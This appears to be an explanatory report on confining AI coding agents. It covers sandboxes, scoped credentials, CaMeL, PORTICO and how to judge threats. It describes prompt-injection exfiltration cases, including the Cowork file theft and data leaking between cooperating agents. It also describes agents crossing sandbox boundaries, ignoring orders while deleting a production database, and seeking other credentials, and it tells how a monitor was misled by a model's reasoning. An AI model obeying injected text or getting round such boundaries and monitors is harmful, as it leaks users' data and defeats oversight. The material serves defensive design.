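This default setup, called casual mode, hides a short list of well-known locations, including the folder for SSH keys, and removes environment variables whose names suggest a password or token. The list can easily miss sensitive files. For example, if it hides a password file, a text editor's backup copy of that file stays visible. The developer's cloud keys are safe from the agent only if the list includes their exact location.

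jai's *Modes* describes two alternatives. In strict mode, the agent runs as a different user with an empty home directory, so normal file permissions stop it from reading the developer's private files. She can also give each agent its own strict jail, which keeps one agent's API keys away from another. Bare mode also provides an empty home directory, but the agent still runs as the developer and can read her private files elsewhere on the disk. It exists mainly for people whose home directory is on a network file system, where strict mode doesn't work.

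No mode restricts the network or protects the project folder. jai's *Security Model* recommends a container or virtual machine for untrusted code from unknown sources, for isolating the network, and wherever an escape would have severe consequences. The developer's package, with an installation script that nobody has read, arguably falls under that advice. Yet jai's overview page recommends the tool for "running installer scripts you didn't write". The mismatch may have arisen because, according to the FAQ, a language model wrote the website from the manual page. The manual page makes the more modest claim that jai in its default mode is no substitute for a proper container, but "a great alternative to using no protection at all" (jai).

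### How much of the reported harm jai would have stopped

The figures from Zhong and colleagues allow a rough test of whether such a tool delivers most of the value. In 42% of the cases, some harm occurred outside the project: damage to system files in 15%, damage to the user's other files in 14%, and loss of secrets in 13%. jai's casual mode would have prevented both kinds of file damage, or 29% in total. Strict mode would also have prevented many of the leaks, raising the total to at most about 42%. In the remaining 58%, the harm was inside the project, where jai gives the agent full access.

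On the best data available, jai's default mode would have stopped fewer than a third of the reported cases. That share probably understates jai's value, because losing a home directory is usually worse than losing part of a project, and developers can often restore a project from Git, the standard system for recording versions of code. But of the cases with a known outcome, 31% were easy to repair, while 40% involved some permanent loss, including work the user had not yet saved in Git.

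For simple rules to deliver most of the value, a system must therefore control what each command can read and send, and provide a way to undo damage inside the project, besides confining the agent to the project.

### A policy for each command

Sandlock, the Linux process sandbox by Wang and Zheng, gives each command its own policy. Wang works at Multikernel Technologies, the company that publishes Sandlock, so the two have an interest in promoting it. They argue that Linux already offers enough ways to isolate a program and the hard part is deciding which rules to enforce and where. In their view, containers are built for long-running services, while an agent may start dozens of short commands a minute, each needing different access.

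A Sandlock policy lists the folders a command may read and write and the servers it may contact. It can also limit the command's memory and the number of processes it starts. Installing the package and running the tests can have different rules, and a program that supplies an agent with tools can run each tool under its own policy. For example, a tool that searches documentation and one that queries a database don't need each other's permissions.

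Separate policies also help against prompt injection, which is most dangerous when one process can read private data, receive text from strangers and contact the outside world. Sandlock can split such a job into stages. The first reads the private data without network access and passes its result to a second, which has network access but can't open the original files. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock doesn't inspect what passes between the stages, so a hijacked first stage could still pass on a secret. Sandlock also can't check whether the developer has divided the job sensibly.

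Sandlock's measured overhead is a few milliseconds at startup and some microseconds per network message, which is negligible next to the tenth of a second to ten seconds that a call to a remote model takes. Sandlock also permitted and blocked what the policy specified in all ten of its makers' tests, but these fixed tests show only that the rules work under normal conditions. Wang and Zheng did not measure how long it takes to write and maintain a policy for every tool, which is probably a larger burden than the overhead for most users.

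Whichever tool enforces it, a short policy has to restrict files and hosts, because a list of forbidden commands is easy to get around. Zed's developers give the example of a rule against any command that begins with "git". An agent can put the command in a script, or write a Python program that does the same thing. Some agents do this even without an attacker. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which a shell command could get around a restriction on the agent's built-in file tools, for example by printing a file that the agent wasn't allowed to open.

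Even a rule that allows writing in only one folder needs careful enforcement. Suppose the agent asks for write access to a subfolder of the project and the developer agrees. In the few hundred microseconds before the sandbox starts, another process replaces the subfolder with a link to her home directory. A sandbox that followed the link would make the whole home directory writable. Zed detects the swap and refuses to run the command. jai requires a recent version of Linux partly because newer versions make this type of attack easier to prevent.

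### Undoing what the agent did

Copy-on-write can protect the project as well if the agent's changes there remain provisional. Sandlock can hold back a command's changes until it ends, then apply, discard or keep them for inspection. YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, covers the entire disk. It holds back all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and the agent can't accept them itself.

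YoloFS stores changed files separately and keeps a journal of every change. By default, it takes a snapshot after each command, which lets the agent see what the command did and return to an earlier state. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before it allows access to sensitive locations such as the home directory.

Suppose the package's installation script tries to read the developer's SSH key and edit her shell startup file. An ordinary approval prompt would show her only the install command. With YoloFS, she sees a request to read the key and can refuse it. The agent sees both the refused request and the edit. It can then restore the snapshot taken before the installation and choose a different package.

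Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes for the user to review, on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, they mistook the harmful changes for part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and users had fewer questions to answer. The researchers designed both the file system and the tests, so the results need independent confirmation. In the 3 tasks where agents missed the damage, protection also depended on the user reading the final list of changes, and a tired user may accept a long list without reading it.

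Many developers already rely on Git to undo mistakes, but it covers only the files they have chosen to track, and they usually exclude files that contain secrets. Git also keeps its history in a folder inside the project, so an agent can delete the history along with everything else.

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, tested a simpler method. His prototype copies the project before any command that might change it, and restores the copy if the command reports an error. It recovered from all 20 failures in the test. But a command that deletes the wrong folder usually reports success, so the prototype would discard the copy and keep the damage unless its list of forbidden commands had already stopped the deletion. Yan puts the added time at 14.5%, but in his measurements, installing a package took 39% longer (6.51 seconds instead of 4.69).

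A snapshot of the laptop also can't recall an email, restore a deleted cloud server or make a leaked key secret again. Yan suggests pairing each outside action with one that reverses it, such as shutting down a server that the agent started. Wang and Zheng suggest holding back web requests until the user accepts the whole step. That could work for sending a report, but an agent often needs the answer to one request to decide what to do next.

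### Protection that people leave on

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every write, shell command and network request. Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people stop considering each request because there are so many. Users approved 93% of requests, but most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the decline in attention is stronger evidence of carelessness. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, though they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked.

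Even attentive users can't always tell what they are approving. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. In another 80 reports, actions went ahead with automatic approval.

Anthropic then added its process sandbox, which lets most commands run without a permission prompt as long as they stay within its limits. Prompts fell by 84%, so a session that used to produce 50 would now produce 8, few enough that a person might read them. The figure supports the claim that a file and network boundary is easier to tolerate than constant prompts, but it doesn't measure how much damage the sandbox prevented or how many people kept it on.

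There is also evidence that people switch off light protections. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of sandboxes that either blocked legitimate tasks, such as running tests, or left valuable files exposed. When a command fails in the sandbox, many agents offer to run it again without one, and after enough of these offers, some users disable the sandbox altogether. One user of the code editor Cursor turned off its protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 deleted home directories most often when people ran Codex with full access and no sandbox.

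If a package manager tries to save a file in the home directory, a strict sandbox returns an error and the installation may fail. Under jai, copy-on-write lets the write succeed in a separate layer, so the developer has no reason to turn the protection off. This makes the argument about ease of use plausible for jai, although no one has shown that people who install it keep using it.

### Secrets that stay readable

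An agent with no write access can still read a key and send it out. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude read and sent out credentials in 24 of 25 tries. According to Anthropic, the safeguards in the model look for actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had entered the request. A human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. Only limits on file or network access would have prevented the leak, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the upload. All 25 tries used the same prompt, so the result is not a general success rate for this kind of trick.

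The light tools would perform differently in this exercise. jai's casual mode leaves the network open, so it would stop the leak only if its list of hidden files included the credentials. Its strict mode should stop the leak because the agent could not read the file. Claude Code's process sandbox lets commands read the file by default, but should block an upload to a server that the user has not approved. Sandlock can block both the read and the upload. A rule against changing files outside the project would not have stopped the leak.

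### Files that run later

Files that the agent changes can still do harm later, when the developer runs them outside the sandbox. Git, for example, can run small scripts, called hooks, whenever the developer does something such as committing a change. An agent that can write to the .git folder can add a hook that will run outside the sandbox the next time she commits. Zed therefore blocks its sandboxed commands from writing to that folder, and the agent can't ask her for an exception. jai can make the same folder read-only, but she has to add a line to its configuration, and the agent then can't make commits for her.

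Protecting .git closes only one route. In a project written in Rust, an agent could add a macro, which is code that runs while the program is being compiled. It could do this with its ordinary editing tool, which Zed's sandbox doesn't cover. The editor's code-analysis tool compiles macros automatically, so the macro could run before the developer starts anything. Zed's developers call the list of such routes "almost endless" and say that closing them all takes more than a sandbox.

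An agent is unlikely to create a malicious hook by accident, so this weakness matters less if the threat model includes only mistakes. It matters more for prompt injection, because an attacker can write the necessary instructions in advance. Running the finished code in the same sandbox as the agent would prevent most of the damage, but the developer would have to do this every time the code runs, including when her editor runs it in the background.

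### Sandboxing with a different emphasis

jai, Sandlock and YoloFS are all sandboxes in the broad sense, although the designers of YoloFS contrast it with existing sandboxes. People who recommend such tools put more effort into choosing good rules and making them convenient, and less into separating the agent from the host.

All three tools give up some protection in return because they depend on the host's kernel. An agent that exploits a kernel flaw could get past any of them, much as OpenAI's agents took over a test machine in July. That risk is acceptable if the threat is an error such as a misplaced tilde, but harder to accept if the agent is good at finding flaws and has a reason to look for them.

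File rules also don't protect remote systems that the agent is allowed to change. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database even though the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Wang and colleagues recreated the situation offline in a project whose tests used the same database as the live site. The agent was asked to fix a bug, and running the tests to check its work erased 1,206 production records. Current models erased them in about half of the runs. When the tests used a temporary database instead, all 15 runs left the records intact. No file rule on the laptop would have prevented the loss, because the tests had permission to use the production database.

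Whether simple rules deliver most of the value also depends on whether one counts incidents or losses. If 99 incidents cost $1,000 each and one costs $1 million, rules that prevent the 99 cheaper incidents stop 99% of the incidents but only 9% of the losses. These figures are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them. For someone with good backups and no access to production systems, the expensive incident may be very unlikely, and simple rules could cover nearly all the risk. The developer in the example isn't in that position as long as her employer's cloud keys are on the laptop.

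## Scoped access and the misuse of permitted actions

Scoped access narrows what an agent's permissions and credentials cover. It is meant to prevent harm that a stronger boundary doesn't, such as the loss of the Replit customer's database, where the agent used permissions it legitimately had.

### Authority and reachability

A resource is reachable if the agent can get a request to it. The agent's authority is what it can make happen once the request arrives. Suppose the egress allowlist on the developer's laptop includes the service that hosts her company's code. The agent's authority there depends on its credential, even though the allowlist entry stays the same. With no credential, the agent can read public projects. With a read-only token for one private repository, it can also download that repository. With the developer's own login, it can delete every repository she administers.

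Few agents control authority this finely. IronClaw, which Pirch and colleagues chose to study as a security-focused agent, has four broad permissions for its sandboxed tools. The researchers would like each added skill to declare the access it needs, so that a weather skill, for instance, can't read private email.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a program that misused authority it legitimately held. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, gave its compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

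The compiler had permission to change that file, but the user did not. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from both the user and the company and had no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because a rule against the billing file would have missed other sensitive files, and a rule against the whole directory would have blocked legitimate requests. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

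Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both names a resource and grants its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. Anyone can type the billing file's name, but a user without a capability for that file would have nothing to give the compiler. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and capability systems are fundamentally different.

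A coding agent is easily confused in this way, because it works with the developer's authority while reading text from strangers. If a package's documentation includes an instruction to send the developer's credentials file to some address, the agent can read the file the attacker named because it runs under her user account. Capabilities only partly solve this. Hardy's compiler had fixed code that would use each capability for its proper purpose, but a language model that holds two capabilities may use the wrong one because of something it has read. It is safer not to give the agent both during the same task.

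The programs that supply an agent with tools can be confused deputies too. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* quotes a warning from Red Hat that an MCP server should act with the requesting user's permissions, but that whether it does depends on how its developers built it. If the server holds an administrator's login, an agent with very limited permissions may be able to use the administrator's permissions by sending the server a request.

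### How files left Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, had strong isolation from the start. It ran in a virtual machine that could access little on the user's computer beyond a folder the user selected, and it could connect to only a few domains. Two days after Anthropic released it as a research preview in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described a way to steal documents from it.

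In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property documents to Cowork and gave it a file from the internet. The file contained hidden instructions for Claude to upload a document to Anthropic's own service using the attacker's access key. Claude did so without asking anyone, and the document ended up in the attacker's account. Cowork's proxy let the upload through because Anthropic's domain was on the allowlist, as it had to be for the product to work.

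This demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but PromptArmor got Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records in a separate test. The researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying flaw in claude.ai, and PromptArmor writes that Anthropic acknowledged but did not fix it.

Anthropic later wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly". The proxy was designed to check destinations, and the upload's destination was approved. Giving Claude a narrower token would not have helped either, because the upload used the attacker's key instead of Claude's.

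Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function the agent can reach through that domain, whereas it had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. The entry for Anthropic's own service allowed the model requests that Cowork needs, but it also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

To close the gap, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to its service. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make the server fetch outside content. Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other program. The rule now covers both where a request goes and whose account it uses.

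The fix applies to one domain, and any other approved site where strangers can open accounts, such as a code host or package registry, would need a similar check. The fix also relies on more custom proxy code, the type of component that Anthropic found least dependable.

Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, described the case as an example of the "lethal trifecta", his term for combining private data, untrusted content and external communication. Cowork had all three: the user's folder, the downloaded file and the connection to Anthropic. Removing any one would have stopped the attack, so the trifecta is a useful check before granting an agent another permission. It checks only for the risk of data theft, however, and an agent can delete a database without any of the three.

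### One repository and one pull request

Suppose the developer wants an agent to read one repository and open one pull request, which is a proposed change that someone else reviews before merging it into the project. If the agent uses her login, it can also change her other repositories and perhaps approve its own work. A better option is a token that covers only this repository and lets the agent read it, upload a new branch and open a pull request, but not merge anything.

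The agent doesn't have to hold even this token. A proxy outside the sandbox can attach it to approved requests, so the agent never sees it and can't leak it. Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials in the computer's keychain and gives the virtual machine a more limited token for the session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own credentials. Hiding a token prevents its theft, but the agent can still misuse it if the proxy attaches it to any request the agent makes, so the proxy also has to check what each request would do.

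A token can also be short-lived. If it expires after an hour, anyone who finds it in a log the next day can't use it, but an hour is ample time for an agent to do damage. Someone has to notice a problem to revoke the token earlier. Anthropic warns that when injected text has led an agent to leak data, the log may show only a successful, authorized request.

If the agent needs to look something up in a database, the developer can give it a read-only role. The agent can't erase records with that role, but it can still copy them into the pull request. Cowork offers a similar choice for folders: read-only, full write access, or write access without deletion. The third option doesn't fully prevent data loss if the agent can still overwrite a file with an empty one.

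The narrowest option is a capability for a single operation. The proxy gives the agent a single-use handle for opening a pull request in a specific repository, instead of a general token. The agent can't use it on another repository because the handle specifies the repository.

Critics of capabilities used to argue that an owner can't revoke one after handing it out. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, reply that the supposed proofs of this overlooked ways of controlling access other than the arrangement of access rights. For example, the owner can hand out a capability for a small program that forwards requests to the resource, and later turn off the forwarding. The developer's proxy can also stop forwarding requests.

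### Separating the plan from the data

Scoped credentials limit what an agent can do, but within those limits the agent may still follow an attacker's instructions. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, tries to prevent this. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains that the design builds on Willison's earlier proposal to split the agent between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools. Outside content goes only to a quarantined model, which has no tools.

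DeepMind found a flaw in that proposal. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never reads them. But the attacker can replace the address, and the agent will send the document to the wrong person. The split protects the control flow (which actions the agent takes and in what order) but not the data those actions use.

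CaMeL therefore has the privileged model write its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Any value computed from another inherits that value's labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. For example, the policy might allow an email to a known address but require the user's approval for an address that came from an untrusted file. The CaMeL paper calls these labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's tokens, they describe data rather than grant access.

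The main test of such designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools while attackers try to inject instructions. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of the attacks and completed a comparable number of tasks. Later measurements suggest that CaMeL completes far fewer tasks when its policies are included. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reran CaMeL with four newer models on the part of AgentDojo that uses the chat service Slack. The models completed 13 to 17 of the 21 tasks without policies and 4 to 6 with them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that policies also halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed in the banking part.

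The two papers propose competing systems, and their results depend on the policies chosen, but both report that policies have significant drawbacks. Those policies are what would stop the agent from sending Bob's document to an attacker. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone has to write and maintain them, and that users may tire of approving exceptions.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. In one example, a program must not reveal whether an account balance exceeds a certain amount. The program sets a variable called "rich" to true and changes it to false only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens, so the interpreter never labels the variable as secret. The program can then send an email whenever "rich" is true, which reveals that the balance is high. This leak is an instance of the limit that Schneider proved for monitors that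 see only the current run.

An attacker would have trouble exploiting this gap, because the privileged model writes the program without reading the attacker's text. The gap weakens CaMeL's claim to a guarantee more than it increases everyday risk. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with machine-checked guarantees. An agent using it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without policies, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

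CaMeL's trust in the user's request is probably a bigger problem in practice. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists it as one of three gaps, along with manipulated output and side channels. CaMeL's privileged model would have treated the prompt from Anthropic's phishing exercise as an ordinary task, so only the policies could have stopped the upload.

### Permissions that outlive their purpose

An agent may need a permission for only one step but keep it for the rest of the task. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, calls this lingering authority and illustrates it with a small coding task. The agent has to add a timeout setting to one source file and carry it over into a second. It needs the second file only briefly, but an ordinary sandbox leaves it available for the whole run.

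Santos-Grueiro built PORTICO, a monitor that sits between the model and its tools. Someone first writes a contract for the task, which lists the files and commands available at the start, the further access that the agent may request, the events that end each grant, and anything that is always forbidden. The coding task then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent starts with the first source file and its test.
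2. It asks for access to the second file. PORTICO finds this request in the contract and issues a handle for reading and writing that file.
3. The agent uses the handle to edit the file.
4. The test passes, and PORTICO cancels the handle.
5. If the agent tries the handle again, PORTICO refuses.

Only trusted events, such as a person's approval or the result of a test that PORTICO ran itself, can end or renew a grant. The agent can't extend a grant by claiming that it still needs the file.

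Santos-Grueiro measured the effect of cancelling permissions by comparing PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions but never cancelled them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to read the file again, PORTICO always blocked it and the other version always allowed it. In six further cases, the agent tried to use an expired permission to change files, alter Git data or contact a server. PORTICO blocked all six, and the other version allowed them all. These results confirm that the mechanism works, but they follow almost directly from the design.

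The utility results are more informative. Across 37 coding tasks, each run five times, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 under both a fixed allowlist and a simple sandbox. About 8% of the allowlist runs went outside the task's scope, while none of the PORTICO runs did. When the agent couldn't request more access under PORTICO, it completed only 21% of the runs, so temporary grants of access recovered most of the lost utility.

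The safety benefit in ordinary work is less clear. In scenarios designed to tempt it, the agent took a forbidden action in 82% of runs with the allowlist and in none with PORTICO, but the contract PORTICO enforced also defined which actions were forbidden. On 14 tasks in real Python projects, no agent took a forbidden action even with full access. The main experiments used a fairly small open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write.

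### Tasks with unknown needs

Whoever writes a contract or issues a narrow token has to know in advance what the task will involve. That is easy for one pull request but harder for debugging a failing test, because each error message determines what the agent has to look at next. PORTICO lets the agent request access when something unexpected comes up, but only the kinds of access that the contract's author anticipated.

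CaMeL has the same difficulty because it writes its plan before it reads any outside content. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted it to agents that operate a computer, where the plan has to cover whatever might appear on the screen. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Other researchers openly accept the restriction. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) recommends a paper that describes designs that "explicitly prevent" agents "from solving arbitrary tasks".

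When the developer can't predict what the agent will need, she can grant access in steps, but frequent requests would bring back approval fatigue. As a compromise, she can let the agent read broadly inside a project that contains no secrets and require approval only for actions that affect anything outside it.

### Harmless permissions that combine

An agent that can read a private repository and post in a public one can publish private code, though reading is harmless if the agent can't publish anything, and posting is harmless if it knows no secrets. Such combinations can also be hard to notice. If the code host automatically tests each pull request, an agent with permission to open one can also run code on the test server, alongside any secrets stored there.

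CaMeL's labels can catch some of these combinations because they record where data came from, but its policies apply to only one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the whole plan before any of it runs. The system turns the plan into a diagram of every path the program could take and tests each path against rules about the order of actions, such as a rule that the agent may not disconnect a computer from the network before someone approves it. If a path breaks a rule, the system shows that path to the model, which can then revise the plan. The check may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops, and it can't account for details that become known only when the plan runs.

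Combinations become harder to control when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes a test in which a coordinating agent asked one agent to read job applications from a database and another to email a summary to a colleague. All three used CaMeL's split between two models, but without policies. The coordinator and the first agent treated an attacker's instruction in the database as data, so it had no effect on them. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the emailing agent, which took the whole message as instructions from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider as well. The emailing agent was a confused deputy, because it couldn't tell which part of the message came from the user and which from the database.

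Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. Protecting each agent individually stopped nearly all the attacks, but the guarantee for one agent did not hold for the group.

### Services with coarse permissions

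The developer can grant only the permissions that a service offers. A mail service may not be able to limit an agent to one recipient, and a code host may use the same permission for uploading a new branch and overwriting an old one. She can add a proxy that allows only certain requests, as Anthropic did for Cowork. But the proxy has to interpret requests correctly, and it may stop working safely when the service changes. Anthropic warns that a remote tool's behavior can change at any time after a user approves it.

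If no one can build such a proxy, a separate account or a copy of the data is often a simpler alternative. In the recreated Replit incident, a temporary database protected the production records without finer permissions. The agent could still erase everything it had access to, but none of that data was valuable.

### Authorized changes with harmful content

Even a perfectly scoped agent can open a pull request that contains a security flaw. Its access token limits where it can submit changes but doesn't check their quality, so someone else has to. Harmful and good changes are submitted through the same operation, so a rule about operations can't block one without blocking the other.

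Someone therefore has to judge the content of the agent's change. Automated tests catch some mistakes, and a reviewer may catch others. Scoped access supports this review by preventing the agent from merging its own change, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege. The protection is only as good as the review, and a reviewer who receives fifty pull requests a day from agents may give each one little attention.

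### Why a token needs a sandbox beneath it

Suppose the developer gives the agent a token for one repository but leaves her own login in a settings file in her home directory. If the agent can read that file, the token doesn't limit it to that repository, because it can use her login instead. An agent that gets an authentication error may look for another credential, as one of Anthropic's agents did.

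Scoped access therefore depends on a sandbox. File rules have to keep stronger credentials out of the agent's reach, as jai's strict mode does. The proxy that holds the token has to run where the agent can't read its memory or change its settings. Network rules have to block every route to the service except the proxy, since an agent could otherwise connect directly with a key an attacker supplied.

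PORTICO also depends on such a sandbox, because its guarantees require that the computer's isolation holds and that every action passes through the monitor. If the agent also has an ordinary shell with the developer's full rights, it can open the second source file from there even if PORTICO has cancelled the handle.

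## How to judge which protection fits

File rules, scoped access and stronger isolation each leave gaps that another has to fill, so whoever deploys an agent has to decide how much of each it needs. The environment that OpenAI built after July is far more than the developer's laptop needs. A cloud company, however, would be reckless to rely on jai alone to isolate its customers from one another.

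### Six questions

Someone choosing protection for an agent can ask, in this order:

1. What could the agent destroy, leak or change, and could anyone restore it?
2. Which sources of harm are credible: mistakes, prompt injection, overreach, or deliberate work against the boundary?
3. How able and how persistent is the agent?
4. Which channels does the task need?
5. How many runs will there be?
6. Who is watching, and can they judge what they see?

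Possible losses come first because removing an asset is often easier than guarding it. If the developer moves her employer's cloud keys to another machine, no agent on the laptop can leak them, and a backup can restore most of what remains. Some losses can't be reversed. She can revoke a leaked key, but she can't undo what a thief has already done with it. When Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package during a misconfigured test, the registry removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it.

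To judge whether prompt injection is a credible threat, she can list everyone who can write text the agent will read. Overreach is a credible threat wherever the agent can get stuck on a task. Deliberate work against the boundary is harder to assess. When Anthropic examined its four test incidents, it found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, and a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. But a boundary has to withstand the same techniques whatever the agent's aim, so these findings are a weak reason to build a less secure one.

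A more capable agent can be less likely to test boundaries. Anthropic gave its models simulated coding jobs that they couldn't finish without probing or crossing a sandbox boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59% and Opus 5 in 15%. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the group, never did. Anthropic is cautious about the exact ordering because the results depend on how an automated auditor set up the scenarios. An agent's persistence also depends on how long the operator lets it work, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code was working on its own for longer.

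The developer should start with no channels and add only those the task needs. A service also counts as a channel if several runs can write to it. Raftari counts caches, file names and even error messages as channels, since agents can leave notes in any of them.

A person who watches an agent may not be able to stop it in time. Raftari suggests comparing the shortest time the agent would need to do harm with the time needed to raise an alert, reach a decision and halt the run. If the agent is faster, the system has to pause it before it acts. He also suggests testing reviewers by mixing forbidden requests in with ordinary ones and counting how many of the forbidden ones they reject.

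Automated monitors need the same scrutiny. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated that claim as true. With the model's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Reading an agent's explanations can keep a monitor, like a person, from raising an alarm.

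### Three designs from one company

Anthropic's three agent products show how the answers change a design. The table describes Claude Code with its sandbox switched on.

| Product | Where commands run | Overhead | What the user must judge | What the agent can damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Starting a container | Nothing | The session's container |
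| Claude Code | Process sandbox on the user's machine | Very little | Shell commands | The local workspace |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's machine | Booting a virtual machine | Nothing | The folder the user mounted |

Anthropic says the strength of isolation should match the user's ability to oversee the agent. A developer can read a shell command that finds and deletes every temporary file, but an office worker can't reasonably be asked to. Claude Code therefore has a process outside the sandbox that can run a command unsandboxed if the user agrees. In the first version of Cowork, no component could grant such an exception, so a tired user couldn't approve one carelessly and a persuasive injected prompt couldn't obtain one.

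The rule is sensible, but a person's capacity for oversight depends on how many requests they will see in a day as well as whether they could understand one. Approval fatigue affected even developers, who are the main users of Claude Code.

Cowork's virtual machine is a stronger boundary that makes a hijacked agent less likely to damage the rest of the computer. But it also keeps out the endpoint detection software that many companies use to watch employees' computers for signs of an attack, a drawback Anthropic hadn't planned for. This gives a hijacked agent more time to misuse the mounted folder before the company's security team notices. A company with strict monitoring rules might reasonably prefer a weaker boundary that lets it monitor the agent, at least until Cowork offers live records.

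The virtual machine also made Cowork less reliable. At first the whole agent ran inside it, so Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and kept code execution inside, a change Anthropic says had little effect on security. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some had to work with databases and other programs on the host. The virtual machine doesn't restrict those servers, and a company's administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

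### The developer's laptop

Once the cloud keys are gone, the developer's main risks are mistakes and prompt injection. A lesser risk is that the agent will exceed its task when a test won't pass. It needs access to the project folder, the package registry, the code host and the service that runs its model. She can read most of what it does, but she can't keep that up all day.

Based on these answers, she should use a process sandbox that allows writing only in the project, an egress allowlist, a token limited to one repository, and snapshots or frequent backups of the project. She doesn't need a virtual machine for ordinary work on her own code.

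The software consultancy Scott Logic points out that she can sandbox only the agent's shell commands or the entire agent, including its file tools and local MCP servers. Sandboxing the entire agent is safer if her tools still work. She should also clear secrets from her environment variables, because Scott Logic found that Claude Code's sandboxed shell exposes them by default. On Windows, where Scott Logic judged process sandboxes much more experimental, a container may be the better choice, even though moving her development tools into it takes work.

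A container or virtual machine also makes sense when she runs a stranger's code or leaves the agent working overnight. Anthropic supplies a ready-made container so that Claude Code can run unattended, without asking for approval at each step.

### A cloud service for many customers

A service that runs code for many customers has to assume that some of them are hostile. An escape could expose other customers' data, and that exposure can't be undone. The service may handle millions of runs, too many for people to review, and a hostile customer can keep trying to escape for as long as the account stays open.

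Here the separate environment provides most of the protection. Each customer needs a microVM or a gVisor sandbox that the service discards after the session. The service's own credentials should stay outside it, no two customers should share a service they can write to, and outgoing traffic should be off unless a task needs it. If the customers' secrets are valuable enough, the provider should also avoid running two customers on one processor, where timing channels could leak secrets between them.

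claude.ai is the closest of Anthropic's products. Before its launch, Anthropic spent most of its security effort on network settings, authentication between internal services, and the software that starts and manages the containers. gVisor itself had already withstood years of attack, while the parts around it were new. Another provider should probably divide its effort in the same way.

This isolation protects the provider and its other customers, but it does little for a customer who gives the agent a powerful token for his own database. That customer still needs to scope the agent's access.

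### An office assistant with email and documents

Anyone who knows the address can send text to an assistant that reads email. The assistant can also read private documents and send messages, so it meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. Nobody can recall a contract once it has gone to the wrong person. The user is also unlikely to understand shell commands.

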